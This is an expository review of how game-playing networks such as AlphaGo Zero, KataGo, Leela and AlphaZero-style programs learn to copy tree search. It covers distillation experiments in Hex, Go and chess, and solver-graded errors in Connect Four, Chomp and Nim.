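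Without any lookahead, this network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned to copy, close enough to half that the two may have been equally strong. An earlier attempt by other researchers to copy a tree search for Atari games had fallen well short of the search it was copying, even with 800,000 examples. The Hex result shows that a single pass through a network can match a 10,000-visit search, at least when the search is a basic one and the board is small. It doesn't show that the network had learned to play the same moves, since two players can score evenly against each other while having different weaknesses.

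AlphaGo Zero needs the correction less, because the search normally corrects its network's mistakes. The network trains on positions from games in which the search chose every move, so if it later plays without the search, it will reach positions that those games did not contain. Even during the search, it evaluates some unfamiliar positions, because the tree includes replies that neither player would choose in a real game.

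### What repeating the loop achieved in Hex

In the first half of a round, the network learns to copy the search. In the second half, it guides the search. Anthony and colleagues tested how much this improved the search by giving each move an exploration bonus proportional to the network's probability for that move. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the number of visits in the original search raised its win rate to only 56%. By the standard formula, these win rates correspond to gains of roughly 600 and 40 Elo points. Evaluating the network made the search about twice as slow, so the comparison with doubling the visits is fair in terms of time.

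They then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't use search during training. Under REINFORCE, the network plays complete games, and training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The original AlphaGo had improved its policy network this way. But a winning game may contain many bad moves, and REINFORCE makes those more likely too. A search compares the alternatives in each position, so it gives the network a separate target for every decision.

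Both methods started from the same network, and neither used a value network. Over five training runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations, and its results varied little between runs. The online version did much better than the version that started with fresh data each round, and keeping all the old data appeared marginally better than keeping only the most recent. Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to the search, which examines several replies to each move and is therefore less likely to settle on a plan that works only against the current opponent. This works only if the search examines the right replies, and which replies it examines depends on the network.

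A longer run first trained only a policy network, on about 550,000 positions. Adding a value network then made the search substantially stronger, and the apprentices that learned from it soon improved too. After another 7.4 million searched moves, apprentices playing without lookahead were comfortably stronger than the full searches from earlier in training. Amplify-and-distill relies on this kind of compounding, in which the fast model from a later round outperforms the slow process from an earlier one.

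Anthony and colleagues also tested their program against an outside one, MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009, with the help of a hand-built theorem prover that rules out provably inferior moves. With 10,000 visits per move, the program trained by expert iteration won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number, 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and could also use its endgame solver. The new program needed about 0.3 seconds per move. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board.

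Small differences between experts also accumulate. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) ran expert iteration in Hex with three kinds of search: AlphaZero's tree search; Monte Carlo search, which played out continuations using the network's fixed probabilities; and Policy Gradient Search, which was similar but temporarily retrained part of the network during each search. With the same network and 800 visits each, tree search was on average about 20 Elo points stronger than Policy Gradient Search, which was about 65 points stronger than Monte Carlo search. After complete training runs, the networks ranked in the same order but with larger gaps, because each round of training with a better expert had produced a better starting point for the next.

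### Where AlphaGo Zero's version differs

In Hex, the value network learned from games that the apprentice finished without search, because generating enough games with search would have taken far too long. It therefore predicted who would win if neither player searched. AlphaGo Zero's value network learned from games in which the search chose every move, so it predicts who will win if both players keep searching. AlphaGo Zero's targets are more accurate but take much more computation to produce. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex system.

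The Hex program did not use AlphaGo Zero's root noise. Its search formula visits every move at the root at least once, so every move has a nonzero probability in the training target, although one visit out of 10,000 makes that probability very small.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network, using it to generate self-play games only if it scored at least 55% against the best one so far. Anthony and colleagues skipped this test because it required too much computation, and they found that they didn't need it. AlphaZero also dropped the test and generated games with the latest weights. KataGo brought back a milder version, in which a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one.

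Such a test can detect that a round of copying made the program weaker overall, but not an error that the old and new networks share, because neither player will exploit it.

### How KataGo separates exploration from copying

During training, the search has to try moves that are probably bad, in case one of them is good, and it also has to produce a target worth copying. These two purposes can conflict. AlphaGo Zero uses the search's visit distribution for both, so if noise leads the search to spend 2% of its visits on a hopeless move, the network is trained to give that move a 2% probability.

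Wu introduced forced playouts and policy target pruning to keep the two apart in KataGo. He had noticed that noise alone often failed to uncover good moves. The search would try an unlikely move once, get a poor first evaluation, and abandon it. KataGo therefore sets a minimum number of visits for each move at the root that has received at least one:

n_forced(a) = √( 2 · P(a) · N )

*P*(a) is the prior after adding noise, and *N* is the total number of visits so far. For a move with a prior of 3%, the minimum is 6 visits out of 600 (1%) and 12 out of 2,400 (0.5%), so forced visits to a bad move take up a smaller share of a longer search.

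After the search, KataGo removes the extra visits from the training target. It takes the most visited move as a reference and subtracts up to the forced number of visits from each of the others, stopping before the ordinary selection formula would score that move above the reference. It also deletes any move left with a single visit. A move that looked bad throughout therefore nearly disappears from the target, while one that turned out to be good keeps its visits. In Wu's comparison of two networks, the one trained with forced playouts and pruning gave less probability to pointless moves near the edge of the board.

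After pruning, the network no longer copies the search's actual visits. Wu argues that there is no reason the best way to spread visits during a search should also be the best training target. In informal tests, he found that some changes to the selection formula made the search play better but disrupted training when the network copied the visits directly.

KataGo also varies the length of its searches, which Wu calls playout cap randomization, because the policy and value outputs need different kinds of data. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy output gets a target from every searched position, but the target from a short search barely differs from the network's own probabilities, so the network learns little from it. AlphaGo Zero's fixed search budget is a compromise between playing more games and searching each position longer.

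In KataGo's main run, a random quarter of turns got a full search of 600 visits, later raised to 1,000. The other turns got a fast search of 100 visits, later 200, with no added noise. Only the full searches became training examples. At the initial settings, this averaged 225 visits per turn instead of 600, so the same computation could produce well over twice as many games without using shallow searches as policy targets.

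Wu measured each technique's effect by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. Without playout cap randomization, the program was 87 Elo points weaker at the end, and training took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. Without forced playouts and pruning, it was 53 points weaker and took 1.25 times as long.

KataGo's network predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. Removing these extra predictions caused an even larger loss, 190 points and a factor of 1.65. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. But the ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner, and training can correct it there.

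Wu's methods have worked in at least one other system. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, start some self-play games from saved positions instead of from the beginning. They found that both playout cap randomization and forced playouts with pruning made their version of AlphaZero learn more from the same amount of data, though they did not consider the test definitive.

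### Self-play chess on a small budget

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested which techniques still helped a chess program when computation was scarce, and several that improved an intermediate measurement either did not improve the program or made it worse. Braun trained the program from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20 for the final run. With 100,000 visits per move, it reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on the chess engine Stockfish.

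Braun tried KataGo's mix of fast and full searches in chess, giving a quarter of moves 600 visits and the rest 150. As a result, 43% of the search effort went into moves that the policy output was not trained on. In Go, the fast searches help by producing more game results, which are scarce because games are long. Chess games are shorter, and the value output was already learning well, so the final version searched every recorded move to the same depth. It kept KataGo's forced playouts and pruning.

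Braun also tried to give more visits to the positions that needed them. An extra network output estimated how closely a search of each length would match a very deep one, and the program divided its visits accordingly. The new targets matched deep search about as well as uniform searches with 18% more visits would have, while using 3% fewer. But the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those from comparable runs.

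More than a third of the positions had received, on average, only 36% of the normal search budget, and almost 9% had received an eighth of it. In those positions the search result was close to the network's own prediction. Braun suggests that such targets are accurate but give the network little to learn. The teacher's agreement with a deeper search was a poor guide to how well the network learned from it, much as the Hex experiment had shown that a network's agreement with its teacher is a poor guide to the network's strength.

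Training loss was also an unreliable guide to playing strength. Braun started with a small network and later switched to a larger one that had trained on the same stored games. At first, the program switched automatically when the larger network had the lower loss. Once, this replaced the current network with one about 270 Elo points weaker, which would be expected to score about 17% against the network it replaced. The larger network had the lower loss because it had trained on the same data more times. After that, Braun required the larger network to score at least 48% in two matches in a row before the switch.

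In another failure, the loop compounded an error. Some chess games run very long, and to keep their endings from dominating the training data, an early version left out late positions and searched them only briefly. The program was therefore trained little on finishing won games, and more games reached the maximum length without a result. For those games, it used the value from its last, shallow search as the value target for every recorded position, including early ones. This made the value network worse, which made games still harder to finish, so even more ended without a result.

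At the worst point, about 30% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of new training examples had a substituted result. Old examples eventually dropped out of storage, but the network had already learned from them and was generating the new ones. The program recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame, ran a dedicated search to evaluate unfinished games and changed several other settings. Because these changes were made together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

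Braun also used chess to test whether later search makes up for imperfect copying. He trained small networks to reproduce the direct outputs of a larger one. With 25 visits per move for each side, the best copy was 176 Elo points weaker than the original. With 250 visits each, it was 258 points weaker. More search made both players stronger, but it helped the original more. Braun cautions against relying on the exact size of these gaps, since the sampled positions always had the same side to move and the original network had a known weakness in converting won games. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the next search will correct copying errors.

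### Which parts of the tree to copy

AlphaGo Zero copies only the visit counts at the root and ignores the rest of the tree. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests a different choice with a robot arm that must fit several objects onto a shelf. An early placement can leave no room for later objects, so the robot has to plan ahead. During training, a tree search tries sequences of grasps and placements in a physics simulator. The policy network proposes the actions, and the value network estimates how likely each one is to lead to success.

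The tree contains a few successful plans and many incomplete ones. Saha and colleagues compared a policy trained only on the successful plans with one trained on every action in the tree that the robot could physically carry out. The next round of search succeeded 32.3% of the time with the first policy and 52.8% with the second. Both rates varied widely, by ±24.9 and ±38.9 percentage points respectively. The second policy also had more training data, 8,655 examples against 1,868, which may explain part of the difference.

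They argue that the policy only has to suggest a varied set of workable actions, because the value network will choose among them. Copying only the winning plans narrows the suggestions and discards partial plans that were going well. Over two rounds of training, the share of new shelf-packing tasks that the policy could solve by itself rose from 13.3% to 20.0% and then to 46.7%. The final system solved 80% when the value network chose among the policy's suggestions, again without search.

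This recipe would not work unchanged for Go. Training on all feasible actions teaches the policy to reproduce its own suggestions, minus the ones that turned out to be impossible. A Go program already excludes illegal moves, so the policy would just learn to copy itself. The improvement has to come from the search's preferences among legal moves.

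## What the fast network keeps and loses without search

A policy network can play without search by always choosing the move it gives the highest probability. Comparing this player's rating with the full program's shows how much of the search's strength the network has learned.

### Go ratings with and without search

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with and without search after a second, longer training run, which lasted 40 days and used a network about twice as deep as the first run's. The network alone reached 3,055 Elo, and the program with search reached 5,185 at five seconds per move. Extrapolating from this 2,130-point difference with the standard formula gives the network alone about one win in 211,000 games, a rate too low to check by playing a match.

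AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, ran a full tree search on 176 graphics processors and was rated only slightly higher, at 3,144. Given their ratings, the network alone should win about 37% of games against it.

The best estimates for KataGo come from Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call KataGo's network without search "competitive with top professionals" in the main text, but their appendix calculation supports a lower rating. They started from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals using 80,000 visits per move. From this they assumed that it would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time. That puts ELF's final version at about 4,395 on the goratings.org scale, where the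 best human then stood at 3,845. An early KataGo network was about as strong as ELF when both searched equally. In their tests, a much later KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this early network with 1,600 visits. After adjusting for the difference between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, they rated the later network without search at about 2,738.

They describe this as the level of a weak professional. The top European professional, rated 2,979, should beat the network about four times in five. The world's best player should lose to it about once in 590 games. Results from the online Go server KGS roughly agree with this estimate. Bots playing a slightly earlier KataGo network without search ranked there among players in the European top 100, although people on KGS play less seriously, may cheat, and can play a bot repeatedly until they learn its weaknesses. KataGo without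 search is therefore much closer to a strong European player than to a top professional.

Even a little search makes the network much stronger. By the same estimates, 8 visits per move add about 325 points and 512 visits add about 1,762. With 512 visits, KataGo is more than 600 points above the best human. For the early network, going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points, or roughly 150 for each doubling of visits.

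The size of the gap therefore depends on how long the search runs. AlphaGo Zero searched for five seconds per move, several times longer than the self-play searches its network had learned to copy. A few hundred of the 2,130 Elo points probably come from this extra time rather than from imperfect copying.

### Why the gap stays open

A network does the same amount of computation for every move. AlphaGo Zero's larger network passes the board through about 80 layers once, whether the board is nearly empty or full of unfinished fights. A search runs the network thousands of times and can follow one line of play for as long as necessary.

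This matters in ladders, for example, where one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every turn. The outcome can depend on a single stone far along the group's path. A person can work this out by following the chase move by move, and ladders are among the first things human players learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. KataGo's network has help with ladders because its input includes a map of the stones they can capture.

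The network is also copying a search that keeps improving. When Wang and colleagues plotted strength against visits for several KataGo networks, the curves had similar shapes, but the stronger networks' curves were higher. If training makes the network without search 200 points stronger, it also makes the search about 200 points stronger. The gap between them can therefore stay constant even when each new network learns a great deal from the previous search.

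More training can still replace search when the goal is to reach a fixed level of play. Jones (2021) measured this in Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. All the networks used 64-position searches during training. He then tested some of the 9-by-9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

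Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. This held down to a search of a single position, which is the network alone. By this rule, replacing a search of 225 positions with a single network evaluation would take about 100 times as much training computation.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other at a similar rate. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve the network across every position that might arise. Training benefits all future games, but the network's limited capacity has to cover all of them too.

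Jones's result compares a well-trained network with a less trained one that searches. If the well-trained network also searches, it gets even stronger, unless it already plays perfectly. Jones's best programs with search matched a solver that plays 9-by-9 Hex perfectly. Nobody knows how far today's Go programs are from perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones on the trade-off between training and search.

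### Search for training and search for play

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested whether most of the value of search comes from using it during play. MuZero can use search to produce the policy network's training targets, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves in the final test. They tried five combinations of these uses on eight tasks: three Atari-style games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9-by-9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

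| Training targets | Moves during training | Moves in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | Network alone | Network alone | 46.7% |
| Full search | Network alone | Network alone | 68.5% |
| One-step lookahead | Full search | Network alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Network alone | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

A network trained with search to produce both its targets and its training games kept about 90% of the full program's score without search. Better targets and better training games each helped, and combining them helped more. Training with a search that looked only two moves ahead produced reasonably strong networks, even in Sokoban and Go.

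The results varied widely around the median. Search in the final test helped only slightly in most tasks but a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require much planning. A network that keeps 90% of its score without search in a typical video game may still lose badly at Go to the same network with search.

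### Chess without search

Chess has become the main test of how far a network can go without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network used in large language models, to copy the chess engine Stockfish 16 (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. The roughly 15 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, rates each legal move separately, and the program plays the highest-rated one. The program runs the network about 30 times per turn but does not explore the opponent's possible replies.

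This program earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It reached only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. With that gap in ratings, the program would be expected to score about 9% against that version of Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach".

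The two ratings are hard to compare because they come from different groups of players. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings depend so much on the opponents.

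The network had trouble finishing won games. When Stockfish's search found a forced checkmate, it also found how many moves the mate would take, but the training data recorded only a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in ten had the same training target, so the network wasn't trained to prefer the faster one. It could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw or lose. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves in overwhelmingly won positions.

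They also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design, in the same tournament. Each played in three ways: with its policy network alone, with its value network judging the position after each legal move, and with a 400-visit search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one move ahead | 400-visit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
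| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The policy networks were 693 and 566 Elo points weaker than the same programs with search, so their expected scores against those programs were about 2% and 4%. Leela's policy network came within 200 points of AlphaZero with search, but Leela with search was much stronger than both.

Better network designs have continued to improve play without search. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a transformer on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. Running once per turn, the transformer reached a rating of 2,347, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, and used about 30 times less computation.

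It also correctly evaluated some positions that Stockfish's search misjudged. In one game, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through. Monroe and Chalmers's network assigned the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated Leela's opponent as clearly winning. A single evaluation can detect a lasting feature of a position that would take a very long search to prove.

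*Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that copying a search is not the best preparation for playing without one. For example, a search might choose a sharp attack because it can find the precise follow-up moves, but a network that would miss those moves would do better with a quieter one. The alternative is to take a network that has learned from search and train it further to win games by itself, using positions from its own play. This may make the network stronger but a less faithful copy of the search, so a smaller rating gap does not necessarily mean better distillation.

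Better networks are still useful inside a search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela to play without search. Versions of Leela that used Chessformer networks in their search won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish competed.

*CHSM8* (2026) shows both effects on a smaller scale. A chess model called ChessLFM improved from 1,687 to 2,001 points when it used its own search, but took about 30 times as long per move. One of the CHSM8 models played about evenly with the searching version while running only once per move, so different training had made up for the lack of search, much as in Jones's experiment.

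### Predicting future positions

A network might also keep more of the search's ability if it learned to predict how the game will continue. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* with a diffusion model, which produces its answer by gradually removing noise. Their model, DiffuSearch, takes the current position and predicts the next four moves and the positions between them. It starts with these blank and revises them together over 20 steps, so its guess about a later position can affect its choice of first move. The program then plays only the first move. The training examples came from Stockfish's preferred moves for both sides.

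After training on 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 1,995 Elo. A network of the same size that predicted only the next move reached 1,467. Adding a 100-visit tree search to that network raised its rating only to 1,469.

In a smaller experiment with 10,000 games, predicting future moves helped only when the model also predicted the positions. A network that predicted only the next move agreed with Stockfish 22% of the time. A diffusion model that predicted future moves without the positions agreed 15% of the time, and one that predicted both agreed 41% of the time.

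These results do not show that DiffuSearch can replace a good tree search. Search normally adds hundreds of points, but here it added almost none, probably because the value network guiding it was poor. DiffuSearch was still about 700 points below Stockfish, its teacher. It also revises its answer 20 times, so it uses more computation per move than a network that answers in one pass. Ye and colleagues call this revision implicit search, and it partly avoids the limit on computation that an ordinary policy network faces.

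### Lookahead inside one pass

An ordinary policy network might also work out future moves internally, since later layers can build on what earlier layers have computed. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Jenner and colleagues found evidence of learned lookahead in 2024, in an earlier version of the transformers that Monroe and Chalmers had trained for Leela.

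Other observations are consistent with this but do not establish it. Monroe and Chalmers found that many parts of their network track how pieces move. One part might connect each square to those a bishop's move away, while another, in the later layers, finds the pieces that can reach a given square. A network would need this information to work out replies, but it could also use it to judge the current position. Their largest network also found every step of a famous king march by the grandmaster Nigel Short, but it saw a new position before each step, so it could have chosen each one without planning the whole march.

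Ruoss and colleagues tested networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Going from 8 to 16 layers raised the share of puzzles solved from 79.5% to 81.3%, but at 32 layers it was 79.5% again. If internal lookahead were the main source of strength, one might expect adding layers to help, because more layers allow more steps of computation. However, training may not produce a network that uses the extra steps.

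Evidence that a network has learned to look ahead is also not enough to show that it has learned to search, because it could anticipate one strong reply without comparing many alternatives or correcting its first guess. Finding lookahead in some positions does not show how far ahead the network can look, or whether it looks ahead at all in positions unlike its training data.

### Why averages say little about rare positions

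Copying a search clearly preserves much of its strength on average. But a rare weakness may barely affect a rating, just as it may barely affect an accuracy score. Suppose two players are evenly matched except in one kind of position, which arises in one game in 1,000. If one player always loses those games, its overall score falls from 50% to 49.95%, and its rating falls by about a third of a point. An opponent who knew how to create that position could win every time.

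The decisive moves can also be a small minority within each game. Crasmaru (2026), in *Searching for Primes*, built a one-player puzzle in which solving a board means factoring a number into two primes. He trained networks to copy a solver that already knew the factors. On 16-by-16 boards, the networks matched 88–95% of the solver's moves but solved only 0–5% of boards by themselves. Most moves followed a simple rule, but a few depended on the factors, and one wrong move could take the network into positions it had never seen. When Crasmaru gave a network the target arrangement on 12-by-12 boards, it copied every move and solved every board. Factoring is an extreme case, since nobody knows a fast general method that a network could learn, but it shows that a network can match most of a solver's moves almost entirely by getting the easy ones right.

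Unfamiliar positions are a problem in ordinary games too. Chess960 has nearly the same rules as chess, but the pieces start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports that the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues drops closer to amateur level in Chess960.

Adding search back does not always solve this, because the search depends on the same networks. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first one, which examines every move in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy network prefers. Even with a perfect simulator, performance collapsed, and in Sokoban the program did much worse than the policy network alone. They think the value network was least accurate after moves the policy network rarely made, and the breadth-first search kept visiting those positions.

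They also trained agents on a few mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the perfect simulator helped somewhat, but scores levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. Very long searches lowered the scores again, because the policy and value networks were too inaccurate in the new mazes to guide the search well.

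## Mistakes that remain in games whose perfect play is known

Finding a mistake that a network shares with its search requires an independent source of correct answers. Nobody has one for most positions in chess or Go, but some smaller games have exact solvers. These work out who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, so they can grade every move as right or wrong.

When a game's perfect play is known, we can distinguish a program's strength from its correctness. A program is superhuman if it beats the best human players, and perfect if it chooses a best move in every legal position. A superhuman program can still be imperfect, because a mistake doesn't change the result if the opponent doesn't know how to exploit it.

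### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) graded AlphaZero-style programs in two games whose perfect play is known. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) describes the game as strongly solved, meaning the result of perfect play is known for every position. The solver scores each move as positive for a forced win, zero for a draw and negative for a forced loss. Win and loss scores are further from zero if the game will end sooner.

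Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with every remaining square below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The solver ignores the option of taking the poisoned square and gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest whole number, counting from 0, not assigned to any position one move away. The poisoned square alone gets 0. With one other square beside it, the position gets 1, because the only allowed move leads to a position numbered 0. The player to move is losing exactly when the number is 0, so the winning moves are those that leave the opponent with 0.

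Kong and colleagues trained each program three times from different random seeds and graded 60 self-play games for each program and board. They also tested the programs on positions reached by random moves. The table includes a second version of the program, which learned from the solver's answers as well as from self-play.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
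|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain AlphaZero | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| Connect Four | With solver's answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain AlphaZero | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver's answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain AlphaZero | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

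Plain AlphaZero did not play any perfect games. On both Chomp boards, it got the first move wrong every time. It did better once the board had shrunk. In a sample game on the 10×11 board, the first three moves were all mistakes, but after that the program played a winning move whenever one existed. The Connect Four figures slightly overstate its errors, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move can count as a miss without changing the result.

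On square Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero found the best move at every opportunity in the two sample games that Kong and colleagues published, one on 9×9 and one on 10×10. But square Chomp has an easy solution, which the program followed. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. This strategy fails on a non-square board because the row and column have different lengths.

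### Better targets for the same network

The second version adds a cross-entropy term to the loss that trains the policy network toward the solver's best moves. The network design, search and value target are unchanged. On the 10×11 board, this change took the program from getting fewer than half its moves right to playing 60 perfect games. The network could evidently represent the right moves in those games, but ordinary self-play had not taught them, which suggests that the problem was the training signal more than the network's capacity.

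The result is narrower than 60 perfect games might suggest, because all 793 moves that the solver could grade belonged to the first player. The second player never got a winning position. When the same networks faced random positions on that board, they missed the winning move in 6 of 35. In Connect Four, the solver's answers delayed the first mistake by four or five moves on average but did not prevent it. Kong and colleagues did not vary the network's size or the search budget, so they could not isolate the cause. More training might have removed some of the mistakes, since their plain programs had only 7,000 self-play games for each Chomp run and 14,000 for each Connect Four run, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

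*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) provides further evidence that the training target matters. It uses solvers for Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex to compare AlphaZero with a simpler method that trains only a value network. AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game, which depends on every later mistake by either player. The simpler method's target is the value of the best position it can reach in one move.

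Both methods used the same basic network and the same number of training examples. AlphaZero's values became more accurate as its search increased from 32 to 512 visits per move, but even at 512 they were less accurate than the simpler method's. When Boige and colleagues put the simpler method's values into AlphaZero's search, the program made fewer serious mistakes against a perfect opponent at every number of visits they tested. Search still helped with choosing moves in a larger game, 9-by-9 Go, where the simpler method without search lost to an AlphaZero program using 200 visits.

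### Why Nim is hard

In the game of Nim, the difficulty may lie more with the network. Players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple rule for perfect play, which uses the heap sizes written in binary. Suppose there are heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
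|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A position is balanced if every column contains an even number of 1s. Any move from a balanced position changes one heap and so unbalances at least one column. From an unbalanced position, some move always restores the balance. The empty board is balanced, so a player who leaves a balanced position every time will take the last counter. Here the twos column has an odd number of 1s, and the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5.

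Now suppose that the heap of 5 is hidden and could contain anything from 0 to 7 counters, with equal probability. The player to move is losing only if it contains 7, since 3, 4 and 7 balance, so the chance of a losing position is one in eight. If the visible heaps were 2 and 6 instead, the hidden heap would have to contain 4, and the chance would still be one in eight. Seeing two of the three heaps therefore gives no information about who is winning. In Go, a player who is far ahead on most of the board is probably ahead overall. A network can start with rough clues like this and refine them, but in Nim it has no such clues until it combines all the heaps correctly.

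In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps started at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the sixth and seventh at 11 and 13. The value network predicted the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. A network that always predicted a win for the player to move would do just as well on five heaps, because that player is winning in exactly nine tenths of all five-heap positions. On seven heaps, the move the policy network rated highest was hardly more likely to be right than a random one.

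The programs' Elo ratings against their own earlier versions rose anyway, although the seven-heap program's rating eventually levelled off. Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery that people can confuse if they judge a program by its rating. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

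One example is a board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player can change the result. A program that has memorised this opening move is a champion. To be an expert, it would also have to know what to do when the heap of 2 and, say, 57 heaps of 1 remain, which requires telling whether the number of heaps of 1 is odd or even.

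### A winning move that four million visits missed

Search did not always make up for the network's weaknesses. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. This leaves a 2, which balances the 1 and 3, while the two 5s cancel out. The policy network instead put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight counters, which loses.

After 65,536 visits, the search had tried the winning move only once (0.0015%), and after about 4.2 million, roughly nine times. The whole five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, about a thousandth of that number of visits. The value network correctly rated the favourite move as very bad. The search probably neglected the winning move because the first visit to it also returned a bad value, much as in the earlier misjudged-move example.

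More search did help in a six-heap position, where the policy network assigned a lower probability, 47.4%, to the wrong move it ranked first. The winning move had only three of the visits after 1,024, but more than half after 65,536 and 99.1% after 4.2 million. But training on six heaps used only 60 visits per move, so a training target from that position would have given the winning move little or no weight.

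Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether the network caused the mistakes. First, they replaced it with lookup tables storing a separate policy and value for each position. In five-heap Nim, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Then they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best plan in this game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. Both results fit the explanation that the network struggles with parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. But the changed game is also much easier in general, so the second experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

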